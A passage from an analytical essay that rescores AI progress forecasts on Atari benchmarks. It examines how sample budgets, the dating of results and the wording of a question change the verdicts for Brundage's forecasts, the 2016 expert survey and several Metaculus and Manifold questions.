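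Bellemare's condition covered computation as well as samples. For the median forecasts, the result is the same under a limit on either, because Ape-X used far more of both. The result for the mean forecast is less clear. The agents with high means used 300 million frames, when 100 or 200 million was usual, so they exceed a strict cap of 200 million, but only by half. An agent such as Muesli, which replays 200 million frames many times through a large network, would stay within that cap but could easily exceed a limit on computation.

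Brundage's forecasts came true as worded, since he set no limit on frames. But he had extended a series in which no agent had used more than a few hundred million frames, so in practice his trend was a capped one. Least-squares lines through the two record series, which include results up to 2019, give about 270% for December 2017 with the 200-million-frame cap and about 530% without it. His range of 300% to 500% falls between these values.

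The date assigned to Ape-X could also have changed the verdict. Dorner uses March 2018, when the preprint came out, and with that date both median forecasts fail whatever the sample budget. Brundage could count Ape-X because its developers had announced the score before he wrote his review on 4 January.

### Rescoring the forecasts

Brundage measured his accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast and what happened:

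$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An 80% forecast adds 0.04 to the sum if it comes true and 0.64 if it doesn't. Zero is a perfect score, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

Brundage's score was 0.22, which is the sum of his 12 terms, 2.68, divided by 12. Changing the two 60% forecasts from true to false adds 0.20 to the sum for each, and changing the 80% forecast adds 0.60. The sum rises to 3.68 and the score to 0.31.

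One of those 12 terms shouldn't be there. Brundage had decided not to count a forecast about how progress in transfer learning would come about, because it only applied if impressive progress happened, but it slipped into his formula. Leaving it out changes little:

| Verdicts | With his 12 terms | With the 11 he meant to count |
|---|---|---|
| As he scored them | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Both median forecasts and the mean forecast false | 0.31 | 0.30 |
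| Those three and the A3C forecast false | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The higher scores aren't a fair measure of Brundage's skill, since he might have chosen lower ranges if he had been forecasting capped results, but they do weaken one of the lessons he drew. He noticed that his forecasts from quantitative trends had done better than those based on expert opinion or on how fashionable a research area was, and he was impressed by "the power of simple extrapolations". Most of the evidence for this was the three forecasts that a sample limit would have made false. It was thin evidence even without a limit, because a single result from Ape-X settled two of them. With a limit, all three would have overestimated progress, as his other errors did.

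### How much data is 5% of A3C's?

Brundage's forecast about learning from less data set the budget as a share of the one used by A3C, a 2016 agent that learns from many copies of a game at once. A3C's successor, UNREAL, learned about ten times as fast. Brundage expected another doubling, which would let an agent match A3C's score with 5% of A3C's data.

Nobody was sure how much data A3C had used. Brundage judged by eye that Rainbow had passed A3C's final score by 10 million frames, which is 5% of the 200 million on Rainbow's learning curve. Bellemare assumed that A3C had used 320 million frames. By his reading of the same chart, Rainbow needed 7% or 8% of that number, so the forecast narrowly failed.

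Bellemare then couldn't find the 320 million figure in the A3C paper. He compared A3C's published mean score with a learning curve in the UNREAL paper, and the comparison suggested about 1 billion frames. As a check, he calculated that this meant 180 frames per second over four days of training. (That must be the speed of each copy, because one copy would produce only 62 million frames in four days, and it would take 16 to reach a billion.) He changed his answer to yes.

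| A3C's budget | 5% of it | Rainbow's need, as Bellemare read the chart | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 million frames | 16 million | 22 to 26 million | False |
| 1 billion frames | 50 million | 22 to 26 million | True |

On Bellemare's reading, the forecast is true only if A3C used more than about 450 to 510 million frames, but on Brundage's, 10 million frames were enough, so the forecast is true whether or not A3C exceeded that range. The verdict of "true" is probably right but not secure, because two careful people differed by at least a factor of two in reading the same curve.

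### Two Atari milestones in the 2016 expert survey

In 2016 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked 352 machine learning researchers when 32 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. Two of the tasks involved Atari games, one without a sample budget and one with a very small budget.

The task without a budget was to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games with no game-specific knowledge. The median answer gave a 10% chance of this by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026, though only about 20 people answered each version of the question. On 1 April 2020, just after DeepMind announced Agent57, Grace judged in *Atari early* (2020) that the task was probably already feasible. The main doubt was whether 57 games could represent "all Atari games", since there are hundreds. Grace thought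 they could, because the benchmark's creators had picked 50 of them at random from 123 suitable games, so an agent that plays them well should manage the rest without much extra work.

The forecast did not limit how much an agent could practice. The professional tester had about two hours with each game, while Agent57 needed 41 years of game time to outscore the tester on the game that took it longest. A cap of 200 million frames would have delayed the milestone past September 2022, when MEME, the agent from Kapturowski and colleagues, still fell short on three games within that limit.

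The other task was to outperform human novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play, again with no game-specific knowledge. Respondents' median estimate was a 50% chance within five years, by 2021, compared with ten years for the task without a budget. They were much less confident when asked how likely it was within a given number of years. Their median answer then left a 25% chance that it would take 20 years or more.

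Events came in the opposite order. The task with no budget was probably feasible about six years before its 50% date, but five years after the 20-minute task's 50% date, nobody has shown that it is feasible. The 20-minute task requires a much lower standard of play, so the budget is very likely why it proved harder than the experts expected.

An agent may already have met the 20-minute standard without anyone checking. Twenty minutes is 18,000 steps, too few for ordinary Rainbow to make its first update, but agents designed for small budgets start learning much sooner. EfficientZero's median was 109% after 100,000 steps. If its median had risen linearly, it would have been about 20% after 20 minutes. That would be enough if novices typically score less than a fifth of what the professional does, but the survey did not define a novice's score, and the linear rise is a guess. EfficientZero's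 results also cover only the 26 games.

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), Rethink Priorities researcher Levermore scored the survey's predictions for all 32 tasks. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of them, while the experts had expected about 9, and gave the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.19. Multiplying or dividing the experts' expected times by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27. He also found that game playing had advanced more slowly than the experts predicted, unlike text generation and coding.

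Levermore's method limits how much the two Atari tasks can affect the result. He scored the forecasts as of 5.5 years after the survey, rounding each down to the last probability the experts had given for a date up to then. The 20-minute task therefore counts as a 50% forecast, which adds 0.25 to the sum of squared errors whether or not an agent has met it. The task with no budget counts as a 10% forecast, which adds 0.81 if one agrees with Grace that it has been met and 0.01 if one doesn't. Over 32 tasks, this judgement changes the experts' average squared error by 0.025.

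### Questions with a budget in the wording

Metaculus is a website that collects forecasts and publishes the community's median. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is its best-known question with a sample limit. A single system has to pass a Turing test, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college entrance exam), and answer a set of language comprehension problems. It also has to learn Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms of the first level, with less than 100 hours of real-time play.

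Agents had come close to meeting the room requirement before the question opened in January 2020. GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that's better at Montezuma's Revenge than humans* reports that the best version of OpenAI's agent found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally all of them. So the Atari condition is demanding because of its limit of 100 hours, or 21.6 million frames. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a 2025 blog post, treats the question as resolved in spirit since 2020 and blames this condition for keeping it open. That overrates the systems of 2020, which still had to pass a long Turing test, but the condition does look out of place beside the other three, because few people building language models have any reason to train one on a 1984 platform game.

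Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reported a forecast of 2036. By late October 2025, the forecast had moved to October 2027, and the question was still open.

Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a much tighter limit of less than 30 minutes. In May 2025 the median forecast was January 2026. Six months later the question was still open and the median had moved back to April 2026.

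Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a question titled *When will SOTA [state of the art] for Atari 100k pass human median and mean score*. It covers "all 57 games" and allows only 100,000 samples. One learning algorithm has to play every game, but it can train a separate network and use different settings for each. In April 2025 nobody had resolved the question, and the odds still put 65% on dates before 2025.

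Part of the trouble is that the title can mean two things. An agent could pass the human level on both the median and the mean across 57 games, or it could beat the human on every game. EfficientZero and *Bigger, Better, Faster* (BBF) met or came close to the first standard, but only on the 26 games in Atari 100k. On a wider set of games, BBF only roughly matched DQN, whose median is below the human level. With two hours of play, no agent comes close to beating the human on every game.

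Converting the limits to frames shows how far apart they are:

| Task | Limit as worded | Frames | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat novices on half of Atari games | 20 minutes | 72,000 | No agreed test |
| Learn Montezuma's Revenge | Less than 30 minutes | 108,000 | Open, November 2025 |
| Human median and mean on 57 games | 100,000 samples | 400,000 | Open, April 2025 |
| Match A3C's score | 5% of A3C's data | 16 or 50 million | True, January 2018 |
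| Explore Montezuma's Revenge, as part of the weakly general AI question | Less than 100 hours | 21.6 million | Open, October 2025 |
| Beat professional testers on all Atari games | None | No limit | Probably feasible, April 2020 |

### What a question has to specify

A sample budget needs both a number and a unit. The Manifold row gives 400,000 frames on the assumption that a sample is one step, as in Atari 100k. Counting each frame as a sample would allow only a quarter as much play. The A3C case shows the risk of setting the budget by another agent's sample count, which its developers may never have published. If computation matters too, it needs a separate limit.

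The wording of a forecast should also cover what an agent knows before its samples are counted, because rules about prior knowledge can matter as much as a budget. A language model that has read walkthroughs of Montezuma's Revenge starts its 100 hours with a large advantage over DQN. In 2018, Uber's *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* reported average scores above 400,000 for a version that used information about the game, such as the character's position. Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021) barred such knowledge, and forecasters expected a record of 1.08 million points by February 2023. The actual record under that rule was 43,791, about 25 times lower. Some forecasters had probably extrapolated from scores that the rule excluded.

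A forecast's outcome can also depend on whether the best run or the average counts. Brundage hadn't specified which to use for Montezuma's Revenge, and a single run in a 2016 paper had already scored well above his threshold of 120%. He marked the forecast false because other runs didn't reproduce that score. At small budgets, this choice can also decide a question about the median. EfficientZero's median was above the human level in two of its three runs and below it in the other, so whether it passed that level depends on which run counts.

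If a benchmark changes after a forecasting question opens, someone also has to decide which version counts. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that scores AI models partly on how many actions they take compared with people, so a kind of sample limit is built into the score. After a Manifold question about it opened, the benchmark's creators made the scoring more generous. They began comparing models with the median human player on each level instead of the second-best, and raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115%. The question's author followed the new rules because the data for the old ones weren't public.

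Whether a forecast comes true also depends on test conditions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. The model used standard software that let it keep notes as it played. In May, traders on Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* had put the chance of a model reaching the human baseline by the end of the year at 16%. That question will be decided by the benchmark creators' own evaluation, so their test conditions apply.

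A sample budget can also depend on how much data people need. Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #2* counts an algorithm as having human-level sample efficiency if it reaches average human performance with the same amount of data as a person. This budget adapts to each game, but somebody has to measure how long an average person takes to reach that level.

Asking the same question with and without practice shows how much forecasters think the budget matters. In May 2025, Manifold traders gave a 77% chance that an AI in 2028 could play randomly selected computer games at human level if it could train by playing against itself, and 50% if it couldn't practise at all. Brundage could have similarly split his median forecast into one version for any budget and another for 200 million frames per game, with the same settings for every game. The first would have come true with Ape-X's 434%, and the second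 would have failed with Rainbow's 223%.
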